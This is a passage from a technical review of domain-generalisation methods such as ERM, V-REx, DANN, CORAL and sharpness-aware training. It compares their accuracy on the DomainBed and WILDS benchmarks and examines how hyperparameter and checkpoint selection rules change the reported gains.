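| Average | 63.3 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 64.6 |

V-REx's deficit comes entirely from DomainNet. On the other four datasets it averaged 69.0%, against 68.9% for ERM. On DomainNet it lost about ten points on clip art, paintings and photographs, and its results varied much more between repetitions than ERM's. IRM and group DRO had similar DomainNet scores of 33.9% and 33.3%.

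Compared with ERM, DANN gained 1.1 points on VLCS but lost 1.9 on PACS, 2.6 on DomainNet and 0.6 on OfficeHome, the last of which is within the margin of error. On PACS, DANN was better than ERM on art paintings (86.4% against 84.7%) but much worse on sketches (73.5% against 79.3%). Differences in label proportions between domains could in theory explain such losses, because matching overall feature distributions then removes useful information. If that were the main cause, class-conditional DANN should have done better than plain DANN, but it averaged slightly worse, at 62.0%.

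CORAL also matches features across domains, yet it averaged two points more than DANN, so feature matching itself probably did not lower DANN's score. CORAL has fewer settings to tune and does not need to find a saddle point. But a method without a saddle point can still train poorly, as MMD did on DomainNet, where it scored 23.4% with a standard error of 9.5.

MLDG's small lead over ERM depends on Terra Incognita. Without that dataset, MLDG averaged 67.5% and ERM 67.6%. These MLDG results are for the first-order approximation used in DomainBed, which needs less computation than the full method.

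### How much of this is chance

The error bars in DomainBed account for more sources of variation than those in many earlier papers, which repeated training with new random seeds but kept the same hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also redrew the hyperparameters and data splits, so their error bars reflect how much a method's results depend on luck in the hyperparameter search.

With only three repetitions, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean. For ERM on Terra Incognita, the interval runs from about 38% to 54%, which includes the scores of all the other methods in the table. The scores on DomainNet are much more precise, so DANN's lower scores there are very unlikely to be due to chance.

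CORAL is the hardest case to judge. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point, but they meant the average over all seven datasets, where CORAL scored 67.5% and ERM 66.6%. That average includes the two MNIST datasets, on which CORAL and ERM tied. On the five real-image datasets, CORAL led by 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.45 if the errors are independent. With so few repetitions, this lead is on the border of statistical significance, and the best of 13 methods would probably come out somewhat ahead by luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no significant improvement over ERM in a t-test.

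CORAL's lead on OfficeHome alone, 2.2 points with a standard error of about 0.4, is harder to attribute to chance. They recommended using either ERM, as the safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average.

### Why the earlier gains vanished

Much of the explanation is that ERM had improved. On PACS, ERM on pooled source domains reached 67.2% with AlexNet in the original MLDG experiments and 85.5% in DomainBed. V-REx scored 71.1% in Krueger and colleagues' paper and 84.9% in DomainBed. The change of network and training procedure added about 14 points to V-REx, far more than any of the methods had gained over ERM.

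Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the larger network, the data augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and they tested the first two. Replacing ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18 lowered ERM's average on the five datasets from 63.3% to 58.0%, a drop about four times the size of CORAL's lead over ERM. Removing the augmentation lowered the average from 63.3% to 62.5%. Augmentation helped on Terra Incognita and PACS but hurt slightly on the other three datasets. Its true effect may be larger, because the pretrained network had already learned from augmented images.

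Some published gains also failed to reappear with the same type of network. During training, representation self-challenging (RSC) repeatedly discards the most active features so that the network learns to use others too. Its published accuracy on PACS with a ResNet-50 was 87.8%, higher than ERM's in DomainBed. When DomainBed tested RSC, it scored 85.2%, slightly below ERM.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from DomainBed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were more cautious, writing that their result does not refute the earlier work because some of the methods might beat ERM with a better implementation.

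A method may also score close to ERM because it had almost no effect on the network. Many of the methods turn into ERM as the weight of their penalty approaches zero, and a hyperparameter search that selects for accuracy on the training domains tends to favour such small weights.

For V-REx, however, the search made weak penalties rare. It drew the penalty weight from between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. On average, ten of the 20 trials had a weight above 100 and only about three had a weight below 1. Those three also needed a suitable learning rate. This could explain the low average on DomainNet and the large differences between repetitions.

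### Penalties that raise the training error

The risk in a new domain equals the risk in the training domains plus the gap between the two. A penalty can narrow the gap and still increase the risk in the new domain. For example, suppose ERM has an error of 5% in the training domains and 25% in the new one. A penalty that reduces the gap from 20 points to 16 but raises the training error to 12% would increase the error in the new domain to 28%.

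In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, Sener and Koltun (2023) argue that this is a major reason such methods fail to beat ERM. They noticed the pattern in WILDS, a benchmark of field data, where ERM did better than CORAL in the new domains on seven of nine problems, even though CORAL had the smaller gap on seven of nine.

Their remedy is to reduce the penalty only as far as the training loss allows:

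$$\min_\theta\;\text{Penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\hat R(\theta').$$

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, which leaves a choice among solutions. In practice, the algorithm starts from the ERM gradient and may reverse its sign for individual parameters where this helps to reduce the penalty. The permitted departure from the ERM gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ over $t$ steps, so training gradually becomes plain ERM. The algorithm needs a separate gradient for each domain, which can slow each pass through the data by a factor equal to the number of domains in a batch.

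The next table shows what happened when Sener and Koltun added this constraint to V-REx and Fish in DomainBed.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 61.9 |
| V-REx, constrained | 78.9 | 86.4 | 68.2 | 48.1 | 41.8 | 64.7 |
| Fish | 77.8 | 85.5 | 68.6 | 45.1 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
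| Fish, constrained | 79.9 | 87.3 | 68.4 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 65.3 |

On DomainNet, V-REx gained 8.2 points and overtook ERM, which is good evidence that it usually fails there because of poor optimisation. Differences in difficulty between styles may also explain why equalising risks does so much harm on this dataset. ERM's accuracy on a held-out style ranges from 12.2% for quick drawings to 59.6% for photographs. If the styles are also unequally difficult during training, a strong V-REx penalty can equalise their risks only by making the network worse on the easy ones.

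Excess training error doesn't explain every result in the table, though. V-REx also improved on the four datasets where it had no deficit, and Fish improved on three datasets but not on DomainNet. The algorithm also has a term that limits how much information about the domain the updates carry, and this term, rather than the constraint, may have produced some of the gains. The ERM and V-REx rows match the published DomainBed figures exactly, including their standard errors, so they appear to be copies rather than new runs.

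The constraint would be harmful on a problem like Colored MNIST, where the shape rule has a higher training risk than the colour rule, because a method that must minimise the training risk cannot choose shape. Sener and Koltun acknowledge this limit and exclude problems in which a model has to give up a misleading feature that helps in training. They argue that their benchmarks differ because a single model could do well in all the domains. A higher training error is therefore purely a drawback on DomainNet, although solving Colored MNIST requires it.

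### Datasets without a reversed correlation

Another explanation for the tie builds on this difference between datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds of shift. Under diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region the training data did not cover, but the data-generating process stays the same. Under correlation shift, a spurious correlation from the training data changes or reverses in the test data. Sketches are a diversity shift for a model trained on photographs, and Colored MNIST is a correlation shift.

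*OoD-Bench* (2021) estimates how much of each kind of shift existing datasets contain. Most datasets contain almost only one kind, and most methods perform better on one group of datasets than on the other. A method's average score across datasets therefore depends on how many come from each group.

Judging by the scores, DomainBed's real images seem to involve mainly diversity shift. ERM does far worse than guessing in the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, but on the real images even its lowest score, 12.2% on quick drawings, is far above the 0.3% expected from guessing among 345 classes. The network's errors on the drawings seem to come from unfamiliar features rather than misleading ones. Terra Incognita may be a partial exception, since a camera trap always photographs the same background and a species may be common at one location and rare at another.

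If no correlation reverses, IRM and V-REx have little to correct. Switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 improved accuracy on all five datasets, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take this as a sign that better accuracy within the training domains is a dominant factor behind better accuracy in new ones. On a benchmark where the two rise together, a method that gives up training accuracy for stability will usually score lower, even if it would score higher where they conflict.

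A spurious feature can also be present without affecting the result. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this by adding a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain remained far below accuracy in a typical one when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added domain, but came much closer to the rest when colour agreed only 20% of the time.

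The difference comes from how often, on average, colour agrees with the label in the training data when the reversed domain is hidden. In the first case, colour agrees with the label on 80% of the training images, compared with 75% for shape. In the second case, colour agrees on only about 63%, which favours shape even under ERM. Both versions contain the same spurious feature and hidden domain, but only the first exposes ERM's weakness.

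Later benchmarks are meant to cover more kinds of shift. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, the NICO++ team measured covariate shift and concept shift in earlier datasets, found that those datasets covered only a narrow range, and released about 200,000 images to cover a wider one.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about the datasets. They questioned whether a network trained only on photographs should be able to recognise cartoons, and pointed out that anyone who needs a cartoon classifier could label a few cartoons. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving data from different cities as more realistic tests.

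They also warned against reading too much into their main finding, that many methods brought no substantial improvement over ERM in one particular setting. Nobody can prove in general that a method does not beat ERM, because the result always depends on the datasets, networks and tuning. They left readers to decide how relevant their setting is.

### Weight averaging and sharpness-aware training

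Some of the more successful later methods search for flat minima rather than for anything invariant across domains. Flat minima are solutions where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss.

A change of domain can act like a small change in the parameters. Suppose the loss near a solution is $\tfrac c2(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, and the new domain moves the best parameter value $\theta^*$ by 0.1 from its value in training. The loss then rises by 0.5 if the curvature $c$ is 100, but by only 0.005 if $c$ is 1.

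Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is one way to find flatter solutions. Once the network has largely converged, training continues with a high or cyclical learning rate, so the parameters keep moving around the low-loss region. The method saves them at regular intervals and averages the saved copies. With the first copy at step $m$ and a new one every $c$ steps, the result is

$$\theta_{\text{SWA}}=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\theta_{m+ic}.$$

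Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages parameters from several points in training. When these points are scattered around a valley in the loss, their average tends to lie nearer the centre than a single point does. *SWAD* (2021) adapts SWA to domain generalisation by averaging the parameters much more densely, and reports better results than ERM. It builds on SWA because SWA found flatter minima than sharpness-aware minimisation, the main alternative.

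Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) needs no domain labels and works with almost any training objective. *SelfReg* (2021), which proposes a self-supervised penalty, therefore used SWA only in a separate experiment and left it out of its DomainBed comparison. This is fairer, because a method that uses SWA should be compared with ERM that also uses it.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) includes flatness in the objective. It minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters:

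$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\hat R(\theta+\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon^*\approx\rho\,\frac{\nabla\hat R(\theta)}{\|\nabla\hat R(\theta)\|}.$$

Each training step first moves the parameters by $\epsilon^*$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies this gradient to the original parameters. With a gradient of (3, 4) and $\rho=0.05$, $\epsilon^*$ is (0.03, 0.04). The extra gradient doubles the computation needed for training.

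Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *DGSAM* that a flat total loss can hide steep losses in the individual domains. For example, if two domains have losses of $10|\theta+1|$ and $10|\theta-1|$, their sum is 20 everywhere between −1 and 1, so the total is flat there. But at $\theta=0$, increasing $\theta$ by 0.1 raises the first domain's loss by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. SAM detects no sharpness at this point, although a new domain resembling the first would be sensitive to such a change.

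DGSAM takes gradient ascent steps on one domain after another, in random order, and updates the original parameters with the gradients collected along the way. The loop resembles the fast version of sequential MLDG, except that the intermediate steps raise the losses instead of lowering them. For three domains, DGSAM needs four gradients per update, compared with three for ERM and six for SAM. Song and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods under the DomainBed protocol and reduced the sharpness in individual domains more than SAM did. DGSAM uses the domain labels only to make the solution flat in every domain.

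The size of the improvement depends on which ERM result is used as the baseline. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* includes SAGM, a variant of SAM, in its June 2026 comparison on PACS.

| Method | DomainBed, conference edition | June 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.8 ± 0.8 |
| IRM | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 81.1 ± 0.5 |
| MMD | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 81.4 ± 0.7 |
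| CORAL | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 83.5 ± 0.4 |
| Fishr | – | 85.5 ± 0.2 |
| SAGM | – | 86.4 ± 1.2 |

SAGM leads ERM by 2.6 points within the newer comparison, but by only 0.9 points using DomainBed's figure for ERM. CORAL goes from 0.7 points ahead of ERM to 0.3 points behind, although the latter gap is well within the margin of error. The highest score in the newer comparison, 87.3%, comes from a mixture-of-experts network, which sends different inputs through different subnetworks, so it reflects a change of architecture as well as of training method.

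### New methods and reruns since 2024

DomainBed remains a common protocol. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, tests a new optimiser on the same five datasets with ResNet-50 and training-domain validation. Several recent papers report gains over earlier methods on these benchmarks, but they usually combine several changes.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, use contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to related images and different features to unrelated ones. They found that the usual form, which treats two altered copies of the same image as related, made results in new domains worse. Their version also pairs images of the same class from different domains, uses stronger augmentation, and keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network.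 It beat the best earlier methods on five benchmarks, even without domain labels. Part of its success may come from preserving what the network learned in pretraining.

MLDG's training loop is also still in use. In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) hold out a domain at each step, as MLDG does, but add a loss that pulls each class's features towards the centres of the same class in other domains. They report better results than earlier methods on the standard benchmarks and on data where some classes are rare and class proportions differ between domains. Because the method adds class-wise alignment, these results do not show that the loop alone beats ERM.

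V-REx and IRM still brought no consistent improvement in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which compares methods on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. The pretrained network stays frozen, so differences between methods come from the training objective rather than from changes to the network's features. The paper's own method, which does not assume a particular kind of invariance in advance, gained 2.1 to 4.2 points on average. DomainBed fine-tunes the whole network, so these gains do not carry over directly to its results.

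Reruns of older methods can give different scores from the published ones. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists 53.0% for ERM on Terra Incognita, which matches DomainBed's result under oracle selection. Its own rerun of ERM reached only 48.6%, with accuracy on one of the four locations falling from 49.3% to 40.8%. The table has only copied scores for the other methods, so readers can't tell whether those scores would also fall in a rerun. A new method that scored 51% would be 2.4 points above the rerun ERM score but 2 points below the copied one.

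## Choosing settings and checkpoints without test-domain data

Anyone training a model with DANN, MLDG or V-REx must choose the penalty strength, learning rate and stopping point without labelled data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to make these choices. Like the training objective, the procedure for making them needs its own assumption about how the new domain relates to the training domains.

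### Why ordinary validation favours a weak penalty

V-REx becomes ERM when its penalty weight $\beta$ is zero, and so does DANN when $\lambda$ is zero. Raising either weight usually reduces accuracy somewhat in the training domains but increases stability across them. Practitioners ordinarily choose a setting by comparing accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, which measures the lost accuracy but not the added stability.

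The linear V-REx example on Colored MNIST shows the problem of choosing settings without test-domain data. With the shape weight fixed at 0.5, the model predicts from colour if the colour weight is above 0.5 and from shape if it is below.

| $\beta$ | Colour weight | Validation accuracy, training domains | Accuracy on the reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 85% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
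| 1000 | 0.04 | 75% | 75% |

Choosing $\beta$ by ordinary validation gives $\beta=0$, which is ERM. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) notes more generally that ERM already minimises the loss in the training domains, so selecting by validation accuracy alone will tend to favour it over any other method.

How much harm this does depends on the size of the shift. According to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), accuracy in the old domain and accuracy in the new one rise together when the shift is small, as between ImageNet and a later replication of it. Under larger shifts, more features become spurious, and the model with the best validation accuracy may do badly in the new domain.

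### Three selection rules

Suppose the training domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons, the test domain is sketches, and there are 20 candidate settings.

Training-domain validation, the rule used for the benchmark results in the previous section, keeps the network with the highest accuracy on images held out from the training domains. This assumes that sketches resemble the training images closely enough for the same network to be the most accurate on both.

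Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation simulates testing on a new domain. For each setting, the researcher trains one network on photographs and paintings and scores it on cartoons, then does the same with paintings and with photographs held out. The researcher then retrains on all three domains using the setting with the highest average score. This assumes that the training and test domains are drawn from the same distribution over domains. With 20 settings, the search requires 60 trial networks instead of 20, and each learns from two domains although the final network will learn from three.

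Oracle selection uses a labelled validation sample from the sketches. A researcher with unlimited access could train on that sample, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 queries per method, one for the final checkpoint of each setting. They don't accept the result as a valid benchmark score, but it helps show whether good settings exist. The score can understate what a method can achieve, because the limit rules out choosing an earlier checkpoint.

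### How much the rule changes the results

The first edition of DomainBed reported average accuracy over all seven datasets under each rule.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

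The selection rule affects results more than the method does. ERM's average varies by 5.1 points between rules, while no method beats ERM by more than 0.9 points under the same rule. Comparing MLDG under oracle selection with ERM under training-domain validation would show a gain of 2.1 points for MLDG, but the gain would be only 0.2 points if both used oracle selection.

Colored MNIST accounts for much of the variation. IRM scored 70.2% there with oracle selection but 51.8% with training-domain validation, against 52.0% for ERM. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx in DomainBed with training-domain validation and got 52.1%. A network averages 52% if it scores about 73% in the two easy tests and 10% on the reversed domain, so neither penalty had reduced the use of colour there. IRM's small lead over ERM with oracle selection also comes entirely from this dataset, since over the other six IRM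 averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

Leave-one-domain-out selection did even worse on Colored MNIST, where ERM scored 34.2%. When one of the two ordinary domains is the test domain, the relation between colour and label in one training domain is the opposite of that in the other. A network trained on either one relies on colour and scores about 10% on the other, whereas a network that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Cross-validation can therefore favour settings under which the network learns nothing. If the final networks guessed when tested on either ordinary domain and relied on colour when tested on the third, their average accuracy would be about 37%, close to ERM's score.

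With only two training domains, holding one out for cross-validation leaves a single domain to train on. The variance of a single risk is zero, so the V-REx penalty has no effect and cross-validation can't be used to find the best $\beta$. DANN likewise has no domains to distinguish, and MLDG has none to hold out during training.

### The dispute over held-out domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that training-domain validation did better than leave-one-domain-out selection across several datasets and methods. For ERM, the difference was 3.2 points, or 0.8 without Colored MNIST. They did not conclude that training-domain validation is the right rule, because no method using it beat ERM by a significant margin.

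Li, Gouk and Hospedales instead recommend ERM with regularisation tuned by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. Their bound on risk in new domains, described earlier, favours simpler models than one would choose for the training domains. They argue that accuracy on new examples from familiar domains overestimates accuracy in new domains, while accuracy on a held-out domain gives an unbiased estimate.

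To test this without the randomness of training deep networks, they fitted linear classifiers to features from DINO, a network pretrained on images without labels. This left only one setting to tune, regularisation strength, which they could search thoroughly. SVIRO contains synthetic images of car interiors, with ten car models as domains.

| Dataset | Leave-one-domain-out | Training-domain validation |
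|---|---|---|
| PACS | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| VLCS | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| OfficeHome | 73.6% | 73.1% |
| SVIRO | 97.2% | 95.3% |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4% | 38.8% |

Leave-one-domain-out selection had its largest advantage on Terra Incognita, where it also chose much stronger regularisation. Li, Gouk and Hospedales call their result decisive and attribute DomainBed's opposite finding to inaccurate tuning. They argue that 20 trials and three repetitions are too few for deep networks. That explanation is plausible, but it also limits their advice. An unbiased estimate from three held-out domains can still be very noisy, and a biased estimate is enough for selection if it ranks the settings correctly.

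*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested a compromise on neural networks. For each test domain, Zaveri trained networks with the same 64 settings, kept the 16 that did best on training-domain validation, and chose among them by leave-one-domain-out accuracy. The score was the mean accuracy over held-out domains minus the standard deviation, which favoured settings that performed consistently across domains. Zaveri developed this rule on VLCS and OfficeHome, then fixed it before looking at any results on Terra Incognita and SVIRO.

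On those two datasets, accuracy was 0.10 points higher with the rule than with training-domain validation (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96). All 14 of the rule's choices had better consistency scores on the training domains than the settings they replaced, as Zaveri intended, but they lowered accuracy in nine of the 14 test domains and raised it in five.

This does not refute Li, Gouk and Hospedales. A shortlist of settings with high training-domain accuracy may exclude the strong regularisation that helped their linear classifiers, and Zaveri's networks trained for only 200 steps, which leaves less time to overfit. Zaveri's full results on VLCS and OfficeHome are also mixed. Plain leave-one-domain-out scores ranked the 64 settings more accurately than training-domain validation on OfficeHome (rank correlations of 0.98 versus 0.94), but less accurately on VLCS (0.67 versus 0.81). Averaged over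 both datasets, leave-one-domain-out selection's top setting was 2.1 points below the best available, compared with 0.9 points for training-domain validation.

With many domains, a researcher can reserve whole domains for validation. *WILDS* (2020) does this and reports results in new domains that were comparable to or better than those from validating on the training domains. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes the same procedure as a way to simulate having limited information from a setting closer to where the model will be used. With three or four domains, reserving one removes a large share of the training data.

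### Rules that look beyond accuracy

Validation accuracy may not reflect the benefit of a penalty, so a selection rule can include a second measure intended to capture it. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes choosing a model that has high validation accuracy and whose features vary little across the training domains.

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, tested a rule of this kind in DomainBed. They prove that, for a fixed classifier, a stricter limit on the classification risk can only raise or leave unchanged the smallest achievable discrepancy between old and new domains. Their rule therefore minimises

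$$0.8\times\text{classification loss}+0.2\times\text{MMD between the training domains}$$

on the validation data, after excluding the models with the very lowest and the highest losses. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under training-domain validation and then under the new rule.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Colored MNIST, reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 84.6% → 84.9% | 77.8% → 78.5% | 10.0% → 11.1% |
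| V-REx | 84.5% → 84.2% | 76.4% → 78.6% | 10.2% → 15.6% |
| IRM | 84.9% → 85.3% | 76.0% → 79.2% | 10.0% → 10.9% |
| Average of 12 methods | 84.4% → 84.0% | 78.0% → 78.5% | 10.2% → 11.4% |

The rule improved seven of the 12 methods on PACS, but the average fell because three methods lost between 2.6 and 4.4 points. On the reversed domain, every score stayed far below 50%. This is unsurprising because, as with DANN, matching overall feature distributions does not penalise the use of colour. ERM was not among the 12 methods, so the experiment can't show whether any of them outperform ERM under the new rule.

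*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses among the checkpoints of a single training run. It keeps those within half a point of the best validation accuracy and picks the one whose predicted probabilities fit the validation data best. In 360 runs on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, with ERM, CORAL, IRM, V-REx and group DRO, this selection rule lowered classification loss in the new domain by about 1%. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points (interval −0.06 to +0.50).

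This rule needs the accuracy limit. When Liu and colleagues selected for calibration alone on OfficeHome, they chose the untrained network in about 95% of runs. That network is well calibrated because it spreads its probability over all 65 classes, so its low confidence matches its low accuracy. But on Colored MNIST the same limit would exclude every model that relies on shape, because shape is ten percentage points less accurate than colour in the training domains.

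Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule restricted to training-domain data can always find the best checkpoint. If two checkpoints disagree on some input, one possible new domain contains only that input, with the label the first checkpoint predicts, and another contains the same input with the label the second predicts. The training data are identical in both cases, so the rule chooses the same checkpoint for both domains and is wrong for at least one.

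Another option is to tune on a different dataset. Krueger and colleagues chose the penalty weight, batch size and learning rate on VLCS and applied them unchanged to PACS. Over ten runs per style with AlexNet, V-REx had a higher average accuracy than IRM, and IRM a higher one than ERM. The advantage over ERM nearly disappeared in DomainBed, with the larger ResNet-50 and training-domain validation, where they got 85.8% for V-REx on PACS, against the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported for ERM.

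### What remains of the advantage

When settings are chosen without test-domain labels, IRM and V-REx lose their large gains on Colored MNIST. Direct-effect risk minimisation kept its gain because it also corrects the validation images. On real images, CORAL still led ERM by 1.3 points in the conference version of DomainBed. In Krueger and colleagues' DomainBed runs, V-REx scored 0.5 points above Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM result on VLCS and 0.8 points below it on OfficeHome.

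Better selection could still recover more of the possible gain. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), selection without test data recovered only about 53% of that gain under one kind of shift and about 26% under another. Better selection also helps ERM, whose accuracy on Terra Incognita rose from 47.2% to 52.7% with oracle selection. That improvement is larger than any method in DomainBed achieved over ERM on that dataset when both used the same selection rule.

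### Checking a claim to beat ERM

1. Find out which data chose the settings and the checkpoint. The name of the rule may not be enough: *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) points out that "leave-one-domain-out validation" in several earlier papers meant tuning on the unseen domain.
2. Check that ERM had the same selection rule, number of trials, network and data augmentation. Scores copied from another paper often fail this test.
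3. Trace the settings that the authors did not search. As with the original V-REx result on Colored MNIST, they may come from an earlier search on the test set.
4. If the paper uses oracle selection, look for a limit on queries and for the number of test domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends several test domains at once, because it is harder to fit the settings to all of them.
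5. Compare the gain with the variation between complete repetitions, including new draws of the settings. Even with fixed settings, retraining gave a typical standard deviation of 2.3 points on Terra Incognita in Zaveri's study.
6. Recalculate the average without the dataset that shows the largest gain.
7. Look for a result on a dataset that played no part in developing the method. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes, researchers who keep evaluating on the same test domains are already using those domains, so they are no longer truly unseen.

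## Comparisons on medical, sensor and other field data

The differences between real hospitals, wildlife cameras or phones arise naturally, and several things can change at once. A new hospital may have different patients, scanners and tissue-staining methods. Field datasets can also contain hundreds of domains, against four to six in DomainBed's real-image datasets, and some use scores that reflect how serious particular errors are, such as overlooking a rare species. DomainBed's main result, that no change of objective reliably beats well-trained ERM, mostly holds on these data too. The exceptions depend on the kind of shift.

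### Tumour slides, wildlife cameras and satellite images

The researchers behind *WILDS* assembled ten such datasets in 2020. Three of them show how varied the problems are:

1. Label patches of lymph-node tissue as tumour or normal. The slides come from five hospitals: three for training, one for validation and one for testing.
2. Name the species in a photograph from a camera trap. There are 323 cameras, and the test cameras are new. The score, macro F1, is an average over species that counts both missed animals and false identifications, so a rare species matters as much as a common one.
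3. Identify how people use a piece of land from a satellite image. The test images are more recent than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.

The collection includes a dataset only if the shift caused a large drop in ERM's performance. It excludes object recognition for self-driving cars in different places, for example, because performance hardly fell. The collection can therefore be used to compare methods on shifts that harm ERM, but not to estimate how often real shifts do so.

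Accuracy can also drop because the test domain is harder. For instance, any model finds it harder to pick out individual wheat heads in regions where wheat grows more densely. Where they had enough data, the researchers checked for this by also training ERM on a mixture of old and new domains. This raised accuracy on the satellite images from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the lower figure was not simply due to the later images being harder.

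The table gives scores on the test domains, with standard deviations between repetitions.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides, accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 59.5 ± 7.7 |
| Wildlife cameras, macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 32.8 ± 0.1 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 31.7 ± 1.2 |

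CORAL was the only method here to beat ERM, and it did so only on the wildlife camera data, where IRM scored less than half as much as ERM. ERM scored higher than group DRO on the tumour slides, but its accuracy varied so much between repetitions that this is weak evidence that it is the better method.

The only large gain in the collection came from a different kind of problem, detecting toxic online comments. The domains are the demographic groups that comments mention. All of them occur in training, but some are rare, and the score is the accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO reached 70.0%, against 56.0% for ERM. Its objective covers this case because the test data are a new mixture of known domains. CORAL and IRM also gained about ten points, but the researchers attribute this to code that showed the network more examples from the rare group. A later ERM run that balanced the classes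 scored 66.6%, so rebalancing may account for much of group DRO's gain as well.

### Adding unlabelled data from the test domain

These first results did not include DANN. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and used them to test DANN, which was designed to use unlabelled data. Hospitals, for example, accumulate unlabelled slides in their normal work, but labelling them requires a pathologist. The extra wildlife images came from 3,215 other cameras, not from the test cameras.

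The researchers tuned every method by random search and chose the settings using labelled data from separate validation domains. On the image tasks in the table, all methods, including ERM, used strong data augmentation. The last column gives the best result of any other method that used the unlabelled data.

| Dataset | ERM | DANN | CORAL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides, accuracy | 82.0 ± 7.4 | 68.4 ± 9.2 | 77.9 ± 6.6 | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
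| Wildlife cameras, macro F1 | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 31.9 ± 1.4 | 27.9 ± 0.4 | 32.1 ± 0.7 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 34.8 ± 1.5 | 34.6 ± 1.7 | 34.1 ± 0.6 | 37.8 ± 0.6 |
| Local wealth from satellite images, correlation | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |
| Activity of molecules, average precision | 28.3 ± 0.1 | 20.4 ± 0.8 | 26.6 ± 0.2 | 27.5 ± 0.1 |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 54.2 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 53.9 ± 0.7 |

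DANN did not beat ERM on any of the six datasets. It roughly matched ERM on wildlife cameras and land use, but was far behind on tumours, wealth and molecules. It also did worse on new data from the training domains. Its accuracy at the training hospitals was 86.9%, against 90.6% for ERM, and its correlation with local wealth in the training countries was 0.50, against 0.66. Alignment therefore seems to have removed information that was useful in every domain, which fits Sener and Koltun's argument about penalties that raise the training error.

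A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain DANN's failure on the field data. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same code on DomainNet, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target, and there DANN beat ERM, although CORAL did not. Access to unlabelled target data thus helped DANN with the shift from photographs to sketches but was not enough for it to succeed on the field data.

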